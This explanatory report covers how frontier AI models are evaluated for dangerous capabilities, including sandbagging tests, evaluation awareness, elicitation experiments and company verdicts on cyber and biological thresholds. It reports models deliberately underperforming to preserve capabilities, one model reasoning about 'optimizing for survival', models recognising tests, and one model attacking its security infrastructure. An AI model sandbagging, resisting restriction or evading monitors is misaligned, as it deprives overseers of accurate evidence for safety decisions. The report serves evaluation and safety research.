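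Evaluators can also choose a proof of success that is hard to get without doing the task, such as the password hash in Zero Energy. They still have to make sure that no copy of the answer exists anywhere easier to reach.

Isolating the scorer completely can make a model look weaker than it is. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents check their scores about eight times as often as human experts do, according to *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. If models work best by trying many variations and keeping what scores well, removing this feedback would under-elicit their capabilities. Evaluators could give a model scores on practice cases and grade its final submission on different cases that it never sees.

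### Apollo's sandbagging test of GPT-5.5

A secure scorer doesn't help if a model deliberately gives wrong answers. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, checks for this by giving a model a reason to do badly. In its test of GPT-5.5, the model learned that a high score might lead the developer to block its release or train the ability out of it. Apollo then compared its answers with those it gave without this incentive.

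Some earlier models did sandbag in Apollo Research's tests. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 underperformed to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. *Scheming research*, Apollo's list of its assessments, records that an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 also underperformed strategically.

GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model that Apollo did not catch sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) on any task in this group. On two sets of questions, it answered everything correctly with and without the incentive to underperform. On a third test, which gave it a reason to score below 50%, it scored 99.6%. OpenAI published the results in the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release.

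But Apollo also read the model's reasoning on the third test. In 52% of the samples with the incentive, the reasoning showed moderate or high awareness that this might be a test of the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. In some, the model called it a sandbagging or deception test. Without the incentive, 0% of the samples showed this level of awareness, which suggests that the incentive itself made the model suspect a test.

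The result clearly shows that GPT-5.5 didn't sandbag in these tests. It is harder to say whether it would sandbag elsewhere, but its accuracy when it showed little or no awareness of being tested is somewhat reassuring. About 480 in every 1,000 samples were in that group, and an overall accuracy of 99.6% means about four wrong answers per 1,000. Even if all four were in that group, GPT-5.5 answered more than 99% of the group's questions correctly. So the samples in which it recognized the test can't explain the good result, provided that its written reasoning shows when it has recognized one.

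Nobody has established that GPT-5.5 always writes it down when it recognizes a test. If it recognized Apollo's tests throughout without writing this down, Apollo measured only how it behaves when it recognizes a test for sandbagging, where it has a reason to answer correctly. In an evaluation of biological or cyber capabilities, recognizing the test could give it a reason to answer badly, so good behavior in Apollo's test doesn't guarantee an honest effort there.

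In Kaur's terms, a clean result is strong evidence only if the test would probably have caught a sandbagging model. Apollo's findings on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 show that its tests can catch some models, but they would be less likely to catch one that more often recognizes when it is being tested. The verdict on whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag in a dangerous-capability evaluation should therefore be inconclusive, with some evidence that it would not. Apollo itself concluded only that it had found no evidence that GPT-5.5 posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic harm through scheming (covertly pursuing its own goals) than the earlier models it had tested.

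This uncertainty matters most where a developer relies on low scores to rule a capability out. The GPT-5.5 system card includes a test made from 20 problems that each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. The best of the three models compared was the older GPT-5.3-Codex, at 5.8%, so GPT-5.5 scored lower than a predecessor. An unexpected drop like this is one possible sign of sandbagging, but 5.8% of 20 problems is only about one problem, and the difference could easily be due to chance. OpenAI uses this and three other tests to rule out its High level of AI self-improvement, which it defines as the ability of a strong mid-career research engineer. (The passage in the card names GPT-5.4 Thinking, not GPT-5.5.)

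### Awareness that evaluators may not see

Across Apollo's tests, the share of samples with at least moderate awareness in the reasoning rose from 11.7% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.3-Codex to 17.3% for one of GPT-5.4 and 22.1% for GPT-5.5. In May 2026, Apollo reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate it had observed.

Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. One reason was the model's strong evaluation awareness, according to a forum post by Ivanov that quotes Anthropic's system card. Apollo had received an early version of the model on January 24, less than two weeks before the card came out. Declining to give a verdict was probably more informative than reporting that the tests had found nothing, because readers could easily have mistaken such a report for a clean result.

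GPT-5.6 Sol then reversed the trend, showing far less awareness in its reasoning than GPT-5.5 did. Sol may have recognized the tests less often, or its awareness may have become harder for evaluators to see. The trade outlet Forkast favors the second explanation because, at the same level of reasoning effort, Sol reasoned more often than its predecessor about how its work would be graded. That is suggestive, but a model can think about a grader without recognizing a safety test, and Apollo left the question open. Evaluators therefore can't tell from a low rate of voiced awareness whether a model is making an honest effort.

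### When elicitation puts a limit on what a model can do

Evaluators can also try to use elicitation methods that work even on a model that is sandbagging, so that they don't have to know whether it is. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI takes a similar approach. As Apollo Research (2026) explains, it requires elicitation methods that minimize the risk of sandbagging, and safety margins for the remaining uncertainty.

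In the Redwood Research essay, Joshua Clymer sets out what evaluators would have to show before they could treat an elicited score as an upper limit. When the danger is misuse by people, the conditions are fairly simple: the testers have to be at least as capable as the attackers they stand in for. Clymer's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for terrorists, who would probably act alone. The contractors would outnumber the terrorists, be more skilled, and have access to the same published research. But the contractors could not stand in for everyone who might improve a model after its weights become public. If the weights stay secure, the developer can repeat the test as techniques improve.

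Limiting what a model might do on its own is harder. Barnett and Thiergart saw no way to do this through evaluations, but Clymer thinks it may be possible under conditions that differ for prompting and fine-tuning.

Prompting may be enough if developers use a version of the model they have trained to be helpful with any request. Evaluators first have to list the plausible reasons the model might underperform, such as an aversion to harmful tasks or a habit of imitating what a person would do. The training will probably remove the reasons that affect many kinds of task. For example, an aversion to harm should disappear if the training includes some harmful requests. But a model might sandbag on only a few important tasks that general training may never include, so evaluators need separate evidence that this is unlikely.

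Clymer suggests three kinds of evidence that a model is not sandbagging: it is unable to work out that it should, its scores follow the trend set by earlier models, or its results form a normal pattern, with better performance on easier tasks. Clymer thought the models of the time could not yet sandbag selectively. The first kind of evidence is now hard to use for the strongest models, since GPT-5 worked out that it should underperform in Apollo's tests. Trends and patterns are also of little use when evaluators don't know what score to expect, as with a kind of task they have never tested before.

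If evaluators can't show that sandbagging is unlikely, they can fine-tune the model on examples of the dangerous task and measure it on others. For the resulting score to be an upper limit, three things have to be true:

- A model that would sandbag on the test tasks also sandbags on the training tasks.
- The training gives a worse score to a model that holds back.
- Training that penalizes holding back actually removes it.

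Each of these conditions can fail, though Clymer expects the last one to hold often, because deciding to underperform is a simple step that a few training examples can remove, much as they can remove refusals.

The condition about training tasks may fail because evaluators have few dangerous tasks. Suppose they have ten and divide them evenly between training and testing. If the model underperforms on only one task, and that task is in the test set, the training never addresses that underperformance. Evaluators could make the two sets more alike, but then the training might teach the model the skill instead of revealing it.

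The training signal can fail if people can't demonstrate the task as well as the model could do it, or can't tell a mediocre attempt from the model's best. This is most likely when the model is better than people at the task, or when its best methods differ from theirs. Training on human demonstrations could then make the model perform below its ability.

Even a good training signal may not remove every instance of underperformance. Evaluators may be able to obtain only a few demonstrations. Training also improves the average score, which rare lapses barely affect. Those lapses matter if a single success on any of many tasks would be dangerous. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts, can't strengthen an approach that the model never tries. Clymer suggests that people could point out approaches to the model and check that it follows them.

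Clymer concludes that whether elicitation works is mostly an empirical question. Researchers can study it by building models that hide a known skill and checking whether elicitation recovers it.

### Experiments with models that hide a skill

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes an early test in which researchers trained models to answer like a strong model when a prompt contained a password and like a weak one when it didn't. They knew what each model could do with the password, so they could measure how well elicitation recovered that ability without it. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to recover it fully, but fine-tuning without them was less reliable.

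Those researchers knew which models were hiding something, but in a real evaluation nobody does. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes a blind test at the UK's AI Security Institute. A red team prepared five models. Cedar deliberately underperformed on many tasks, and Oak only on hacking challenges. The other three did not sandbag, though two of them had harmless quirks meant to attract suspicion. A blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tasks.

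In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could also fine-tune the models. The table shows how likely the team thought it was that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | After phase one | After fine-tuning |
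|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on one task | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

After phase one, the team was right about only one model, Oak. It had also written that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a weaker model, so its transcripts contained nothing suspicious. Yew was a copy of a small model that the team already knew to be honest, with inactive layers added to make it look larger. The team expected more from a model of that size and read its ordinary errors as deliberate. These figures may be exaggerated, because under the rules the team could win only by giving every sandbagging model at least 90%.

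The probes did better and correctly indicated deception in Cedar on many tasks. But they also reacted to the harmless quirks in other models, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

Fine-tuning worked much better. The team trained a model on one correct solution that a stronger model had written for a task in the evaluation. This raised Cedar's performance above the level its password unlocked, and the team changed its mind about Cedar. After the game, Taylor and colleagues found that the same method would have worked on Oak. One demonstration raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by about 35 percentage points.

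During the game, though, the team ran out of time to train any model on those challenges. It still cut its estimate for Oak from 93% to 49%, giving up the one correct answer it had. In phase one, the team had seen Oak repeatedly fail to use its tools on those challenges and improve by 8 percentage points when the prompt changed. Because the team hadn't fine-tuned Oak on them, it had little reason to discount that evidence. It finished with two correct answers out of five.

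These results fit Clymer's conditions well. A model that sandbags an evaluation very likely also underperforms when it is trained on a task from that evaluation, and this training recovered the full performance of both sandbagging models. Training on a different task helped with Cedar, which underperformed broadly, but not with Oak. Training the models not to refuse requests had no effect on either, although developers commonly prepare models for dangerous-capability evaluations in this way.

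Fine-tuning was less good at showing whether a model had been holding back, because honest models sometimes improved too. One of them, Baobab, gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, and the team kept accusing it of holding back. Oak gained 35 points, but its password had unlocked only 13, so some of the improvement was new learning, or ability that neither the password nor ordinary prompting had brought out. Testing the model at several points in its training and keeping the best result also inflated the gains slightly.

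When judging capability, a somewhat inflated score is a safer error than one that is too low. If a model still scores far below the threshold after this training, evaluators have a much better case for ruling the capability out than its original score gave them. They still have reason to find out whether the model was sandbagging. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* points out that a model that hides its abilities may be deceptive in other ways too.

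Fine-tuning may not work as well against real sandbagging. The red team trained its models directly to underperform, and Taylor and colleagues caution that this may be easier to remove than a strategy a model develops itself. But a model that had to reason about when to underperform might be easier to catch. The game can't provide a reliable detection rate because it involved one blue team and both sandbagging models came from the same original model.

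The method also needs correct demonstrations, which are hard to produce for tasks without one right answer, and many dangerous-capability evaluations use such tasks. Outside evaluators often can't use the method because developers don't always let them train the model.

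## What Anthropic and OpenAI decide when they cannot rule a capability out

Companies often release models before anyone has settled these doubts. Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have announced several times that they could not rule out a dangerous capability, and have then applied the safeguards they would require if the model had it. METR's default rule is likewise to treat an inconclusive verdict as if the model had reached the threshold. In June 2026, however, Anthropic concluded that its model had not reached a more serious biological threshold, despite worrying evidence.

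### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities. In 2025 it linked capability thresholds to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are sets of safeguards. Every Claude model before Opus 4 had the ASL-2 safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic designed ASL-3 to withstand more sophisticated attackers, but not state attackers.

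Anthropic had to judge whether Opus 4 could help people with basic scientific training develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had decided that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3. Opus 4 did better, for example in helping people with the written task about reconstructing a virus. Anthropic later explained that because results were improving, it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help such people develop these weapons.

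The results didn't rule the capability in either. Anthropic announced that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 but would apply it anyway. It said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold. According to the announcement, the RSP required stronger safeguards unless Anthropic had determined that a model was "sufficiently far below" the threshold. An inconclusive verdict so seems to have been enough to make ASL-3 compulsory, although Anthropic described applying it as a proactive step.

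The new safeguards were narrow. Classifiers checked prompts and answers in real time and blocked help with long, multi-step work on these weapons. Anthropic concentrated on preventing universal jailbreaks, methods that consistently get past a model's safeguards, and did not try to stop people from extracting single, widely available facts. It also used more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights. For example, two people had to authorize access to the weights, and limits on outgoing data would slow anyone trying to copy such large files.

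According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began preparing the ASL-3 safeguards because it expected that its next models might need them. Early preparation makes a precautionary verdict easier to act on, because a company without working safeguards would have to delay the release or ignore the doubt.

### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code. OpenAI's High threshold in biology is the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI reported no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this, but treated it as having reached the threshold.

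The evidence was mixed. On questions about fixing mistakes in published laboratory protocols, ChatGPT agent beat earlier models but scored below the median expert's 42%. On questions about practical know-how that is hard to find in print, it scored above the 80th percentile of experts with PhDs. Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with the model and rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers from neighboring fields. A novice would still need laboratory skills, and some of the model's errors could set back even a semi-experienced person by months.

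SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, had technical problems during two of its tests. The model stopped carrying out long chains of searches and began answering after a single reasoning step of about 15 seconds. It then scored below OpenAI's older o3, but those scores are weak evidence of what it could do when working properly. On ten questions that depended on a thorough literature search, it answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5.

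AI Lab Watch, in *ChatGPT Agent*, noted that the model performed similarly to past models like o3 on OpenAI's tests. OpenAI changed the verdict because its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and several small improvements could together take a model across the threshold even if each looked minor. A company that compares each model only with the last one might never notice the crossing, and OpenAI's reasoning guards against that. But the same reasoning could have applied to o3, which had similar scores. One possible explanation for the different treatment is that the new model is better at combining many sources.

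OpenAI monitored all of the model's traffic in two stages. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a reasoning model then checked whether each answer was safe to show. OpenAI also banned users who sought help with biological threats, and began building a program to give vetted researchers fuller access. As a precaution, OpenAI also treated GPT-5 as High capability.

### GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026

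In November 2025, OpenAI judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was below its High threshold for cybersecurity, but predicted that models would cross it soon. On February 5, 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains the decision. OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. It chose a test for each skill and set a "canary threshold", a score indicating that the model may have High capability.

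| Skill | Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws | Professional hacking challenges | About the same as its successor | About the same as its predecessor |
| Operating consistently | CVE-Bench (flaws in web applications) | 87% | 90% |
| Attacking from start to finish | Cyber Range (simulated networks) | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach all three canary thresholds. OpenAI considers this "necessary but not sufficient" for High, because the tests leave out much of what makes a real attack hard. The test networks, for instance, had no defenders who might notice and disrupt the attack. OpenAI therefore rules out High for a model that misses any of the thresholds, but treats the result as inconclusive if the model reaches all three.

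The scheme therefore depends mostly on the claim that a model that misses a threshold lacks a necessary skill. That inference is only as good as the elicitation, and it can depend on small differences in scores. OpenAI had ruled out High for GPT-5.2-Codex because the model was not consistent enough. CVE-Bench, the test of consistency, had 34 challenges with three attempts each, so the difference between 87% and 90% is about three runs out of 102. If the threshold lay between those scores, the two models' different results on this test could be due to chance. The improvement on Cyber Range was much larger, although a model passes a scenario there if it succeeds at least once in 16 trials.

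Irregular, an outside security lab, also found mixed results. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% of attempts at simulated network attacks but solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of longer, more realistic operations. Those failures are evidence against High capability, but like any series of failures, they can't rule it out on their own.

OpenAI also had to allow for refusals and sandbagging. It counts refusals as successes when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, which is one of METR's methods for handling spurious failures. Apollo Research reported that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes sandbagged on questions about biology or chemistry and in some cases reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its release. OpenAI was already treating the model as High in biology, so low scores there could not lead it to withhold safeguards. This is an advantage of a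 precautionary verdict over a verdict of "ruled out", which relies on low scores reflecting what the model can do.

For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored its use, and sent some risky traffic to a less capable model. Users who often did advanced security work had to verify their identity to keep full access.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, left out the verdict's uncertainty when he called GPT-5.3-Codex the first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). In the system card, OpenAI says only that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level.

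### Astra, August and September 2026

OpenAI eventually replaced an inconclusive verdict on Astra with a firm one. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) appeared on August 7, the day after the company concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level. It cited expert assessments and internal tests from the previous few days, but gave no scores.

OpenAI paused work that did not meet its new security requirements and began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff. Staff are then expected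 to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, which is similar to how OpenAI treats an unresolved test.

OpenAI also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until August 28. It did this partly because of doubts about Astra and partly in response to its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

By September 1, OpenAI had much stronger evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known software flaws. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI made a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. On this version, Astra got its own code to run far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox when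 the browser opened a web page. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to take full control, starting from an ordinary account.

These successes were against real software, so they depend less on a proxy than the Cyber Range results do. But the Critical threshold requires success against "many" hardened critical systems without human intervention. OpenAI's announcement describes a few targets and doesn't report how often Astra succeeded in the expert-led tests or how much the experts guided it. Inferring from a few targets that Astra could succeed against many seems reasonable, especially since wrongly clearing such a model would be much worse than wrongly restricting it.

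The firm verdict changed less than it might have, because OpenAI had already tightened its controls while it was still unsure. For the release, it initially limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining requests, about one in twelve, got past the model's own training, so other safeguards had to stop them.

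OpenAI also built a test in which a model could attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving its assigned task. Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Astra's result is encouraging, but a model that recognized it was being tested would also have avoided the attack.

### Why Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published on June 9, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and then use, known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading experts whose skills are the main obstacle to developing *new* weapons of this kind, so that a well-resourced team could do the whole project without recruiting one.

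Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, although the model's automated test results were uneven. It scored 0.56 on a set of virology questions, compared with an expert average of 0.22, but in a test of whether it could evade DNA-order screening, it succeeded for only 2 of 10 pathogens. The low score mattered little because Anthropic would assign the model to CB-1 "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary".

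For CB-2, the strongest evidence of danger came from a harmless exercise in plant biology. Six PhD biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an expert in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to design a defense against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

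Anthropic suggested that Mythos 5 had "nullified" the specialists' advantage. Six teams are too few to establish this, since non-specialists would take the top two places one time in five if the ranking were random. All the teams also used the model, so nobody knows whether the specialists would have won without it. Finding no difference between the groups suggests danger here, but this result is just as easy to overread as a null result that suggests safety.

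Other evidence also suggested that the model was close to CB-2. Mythos 5 matched top job candidates at designing RNA sequences, and several expert testers reported that it did work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant. Anthropic concluded that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, and could "materially increase their chances of success" at developing a new biological weapon.

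Anthropic nevertheless judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, mainly because the model rarely produced ideas that experts considered new and because it showed poor judgment. It carried out plans whose flaws it had already identified, and it underestimated how errors add up over a long project. In an uplift trial, five teams of three used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and every plan had critical gaps.

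The two conclusions are consistent because CB-2 is about replacing experts, and a model can speed up a team of experts without replacing any of them. The weaknesses are better evidence than a low score alone because different groups of testers described the same ones.

Some of Anthropic's other arguments are weaker. It could not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory, which leaves open whether they would work. It also argued that people need a lot of scientific and AI expertise to get the model's best performance, but the well-resourced team in the definition of CB-2 would presumably have both. And Anthropic itself expected better prompting and harnesses to fix some of the model's faults, such as inventing citations and dropping constraints in long sessions. METR would probably class such faults as spurious failures.

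The main difference from the earlier cases is the default. With CB-1, Anthropic assumed the model had reached the threshold unless strong evidence showed otherwise. With CB-2, it chose the answer that the evidence made more likely, though it placed the model "near the border" and called the judgment "much less clear" than before. OpenAI would probably have concluded "cannot rule out" from the same evidence under the rule it applied to Astra in August.

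Anthropic still added safeguards when it released the model to the public as Claude Fable 5. New classifiers send requests about advanced biology to a weaker model, and Anthropic planned to give vetted users access to the full biological capabilities. But it kept its existing ASL-3 security, and acknowledged that a determined, well-resourced state would have a significant chance of getting the unprotected model, for instance by stealing the weights. It didn't think such states were prioritizing this.

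Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, reaches the same conclusion on CB-2, "with some uncertainty", and keeps the same biological safeguards. On a test of running influence campaigns, a version of the model without safeguards scored in the range associated with one of Anthropic's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic's verdict was "inconclusive" because the test had become too easy to tell strong models apart and its targets were simulated people. Both are good reasons to distrust the score, but the card's summary doesn't link this verdict to any safeguard.

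### Safety buffers and early warnings

When test results leave it unclear whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, the company has little time to prepare. Google DeepMind tries to get an earlier warning. Its Frontier Safety Framework defines capability thresholds, called "Critical Capability Levels", and sets a lower alert threshold on the tests for each. A model that reaches the alert threshold might reach the critical level before the next round of testing, so Google DeepMind assesses how close the model is and prepares a response. The gap between the two levels is the safety buffer. If progress speeds up, the company can test more often or lower the alert threshold.

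Suppose a score of 60% on a test would mean that a model is dangerous. The developer tests every three months, and new models typically gain 10 points in that time. It expects better elicitation to add at most another 15 points, so it should set the alert at 35%, which leaves a 25-point buffer. If better elicitation adds much more than 15 points, as Naptime did for GPT-4 Turbo, the buffer is too small.

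OpenAI's canary thresholds serve a similar purpose, and the 2025 version of Anthropic's RSP had a buffer in the words "sufficiently far below".

Anthropic rewrote the RSP in February 2026. According to the Mythos 5 card, the company now regularly publishes Risk Reports that consider capabilities, threats and safeguards together and estimate the overall risk. Anthropic must publish a risk analysis of any new model that is significantly more capable than all those it has already publicly analyzed. An unresolved test result thus becomes one part of a judgment about overall risk and is less closely tied to a fixed set of safeguards. Transformer reported that the rewrite also dropped Anthropic's promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

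When safeguards already keep the risk low, Anthropic may also give less detail on whether a model has crossed a threshold. This saves effort on a question that wouldn't change the decision. But outsiders then learn less about what the model can do, and if the safeguards later failed, they would need that information.

### Criticism of the companies' reports

In 2025 AI Lab Watch, which tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued that the companies' evaluation reports mostly don't support their claims of safety. Its main complaint was that the companies often report strong results on biology and cyber tests without explaining why those results still indicate that the model is safe. The Mythos 5 card partly addresses this complaint, because it lists the evidence for CB-2 and the weaknesses that Anthropic thought outweighed it, so readers can see the reasoning even if they disagree with it.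 But the card doesn't specify what result would have changed the verdict.

Few companies specify in advance what they will do when they cannot rule a capability out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' frameworks between 8% and 35%, and found that they generally set no numerical limit on acceptable risk and no capability level at which the company would pause development. Without such rules, a company has to decide what its evidence means after seeing the results, when a release may depend on the answer.

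*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the related charge that Anthropic changed a commitment before fulfilling it. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it announced that it had ruled out that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-4, although its published policy did not define ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had redefined the levels as sets of safeguards. On that reading, Anthropic could rule out the need for ASL-4 safeguards before designing them, provided it had defined the capability that would require them. The reply doesn't resolve the complaint about the changed commitment.

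Companies also replace tests once models do well on them, which can look like a way to put off an unwelcome verdict. In July 2025 OpenAI introduced a new set of hacking challenges on which models scored roughly 30–50% lower. By February 2026 it reported only the professional-level challenges and had added four scenarios to its Cyber Range. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 53% on the expanded range, but would have passed 8 of 11 scenarios, or 73%, without the additions. If a company makes a test harder but keeps the same numerical threshold, a model has to be more capable to reach it.

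OpenAI says it removed tasks that were trivial or didn't test meaningful skills. This reason has some merit, since a test that every model passes can't distinguish a dangerous one. OpenAI also ran some older models on the new tests for comparison, and GPT-5.3-Codex still reached the canary threshold on the harder Cyber Range. But the text of the card doesn't give the thresholds as numbers, so readers can't check whether OpenAI adjusted them. Anthropic handled a similar change better in its test of RNA design. It found and reported new measures that better separated its latest models, but still applied its benchmarks to the original measures.

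Precautions taken on weak evidence can also interfere with legitimate work and require more computing power. OpenAI tuned its biology monitors for ChatGPT agent to catch as much dangerous content as possible, and accepted more false alarms. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the second-stage monitor caught 84% of the dangerous content, but 35% of what it flagged was harmless. Anthropic expected Fable 5.1's classifiers to keep blocking some benign work, and OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including defensive security work and some tasks unrelated to security. Monitoring the most capable models also adds roughly 20% to the computing power OpenAI uses to run them.

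Trusted-access programs ease the restrictions on researchers and defenders who can pass the vetting, but not on others. A precautionary verdict is also hard to reverse, since a company would need strong evidence that the capability is absent. In May 2025, Anthropic left open the possibility of lifting ASL-3 from Opus 4. By June 2026, it had applied the same kind of classifiers to all its recent frontier models.

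## Proposals of 2026 for verdicts with more than two outcomes

Anthropic and OpenAI often had to decide what an unclear result meant after seeing it. Several papers from 2026 instead define the possible verdicts in advance, including verdicts for inconclusive tests. This section applies four of these schemes to a dangerous-capability evaluation, although they concern other subjects: AI research agents, fault detection in a simulated system, commercial AI products and AI-assisted engineering.

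A two-outcome verdict can hide whether an AI agent avoided harm by choosing a safe action or by failing to do anything useful. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored eight agents that operate phones at 684 risky moments, such as a page that demands payment before a download. AutoGLM 9B avoided the harmful action 90.5% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 89.6%, but Gemini chose the safe action in 62.0% of cases and AutoGLM in 19.0%. In another 71.5% of cases, AutoGLM avoided harm but did nothing useful, and it might cause more harm if it became more capable.

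### Twenty planned runs, six crashes

Suppose evaluators test whether a model can take control of a server on a simulated company network. They set the threshold at a 15% success rate, plan 20 runs and accept a 5% chance of wrongly clearing the model. Six runs crash. The model fails in the other fourteen and reaches the server in only three of them.

If the evaluators count the crashes as failures, they have no successes in 20 runs. The upper bound on the success rate is then 13.9%, and they rule the capability out. If they count only the completed runs, the bound is 19.3% and the verdict is inconclusive.

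If a report allowed only "reached" and "not reached", a verdict of "not reached" would hide the six runs that tested nothing. It would be more cautious to report "reached", but then readers couldn't tell this model from one that succeeded every time.

The evaluators could have foreseen the problem. Kaur argues that before evaluators settle a test's design, they should calculate what the test will be able to show. Ruling out a 15% success rate takes at least 19 failures in a row, so this plan could lose only one run to a crash.

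Leaving out the crashed runs also assumes that the model didn't cause the crashes. An agent that attacks a server may bring it down, in which case the lost runs could include its best attempts.

### Two kinds of "inconclusive", and a third

*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Discovery Certification Protocol for results produced by AI research agents. It tests whether an agent could have reached its result without what it learned from its own experiments. Auditors give fresh agents the same model, starting information and budget, but withhold the experimental findings. If a fresh agent gets about the same score, the original agent's experiments weren't necessary.

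This resembles a test for ruling out a capability, because a favorable verdict requires that nobody succeeds. The protocol has four verdicts:

- *Pass*: no fresh agent succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate is below the limit, and the audit meets all its other conditions.
- *Refuted*: a fresh agent verifiably succeeds, or the claim fails in another confirmed way.
- *Inconclusive*: the audit is incomplete, or the results are too uncertain statistically.
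- *Not evaluated*: auditors skipped an optional part, or could not reach it because an earlier requirement was unmet.

Before the run, auditors register the model, tools, budget, number of attempts, limit and analysis. They keep every attempt they start in the record, including those that crash or time out. They also divide the permitted chance of error among all the audits they might start, and even an incomplete audit uses up its share. This removes the advantage of abandoning a test that is going badly and starting again. If the cyber evaluators wanted to allow two full tests, each with a 2.5% chance of error, they would need 23 failures in a row instead of 19.

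In two audits based on real data, Ning and colleagues saw no successes in 96 attempts. With a 1% chance of error, the upper bound on the success rate was 4.7%, just below their 5% limit, so both results passed. Both audits were inconclusive on an optional question about whether experimental feedback helped the agent. One was incomplete because protected data had changed, which left 59 usable comparisons out of 60. In the other, the confidence intervals were too wide. Reporting these problems separately is useful because the first requires a repair and the second requires more data.

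Ning and colleagues also amended the second audit's rules so that certain timeouts counted as failed attempts. They recorded the decision under both versions, and the final verdict was the same. In the cyber evaluation, a similar change could clear the model, so evaluators need to decide before the first run how to treat crashes.

The protocol's two kinds of "inconclusive" don't cover weak elicitation. The positive controls in Ning and colleagues' real-data audits only required an agent to copy a marker from a file and submit a finish action, and all 45 succeeded. An equivalent control in the cyber evaluation would show that the agent can issue commands, but not that the harness brings out its best performance. Dangerous-capability evaluations therefore need a third kind for weak elicitation, which would cover METR's doubts about o1.

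### A separate answer to each question

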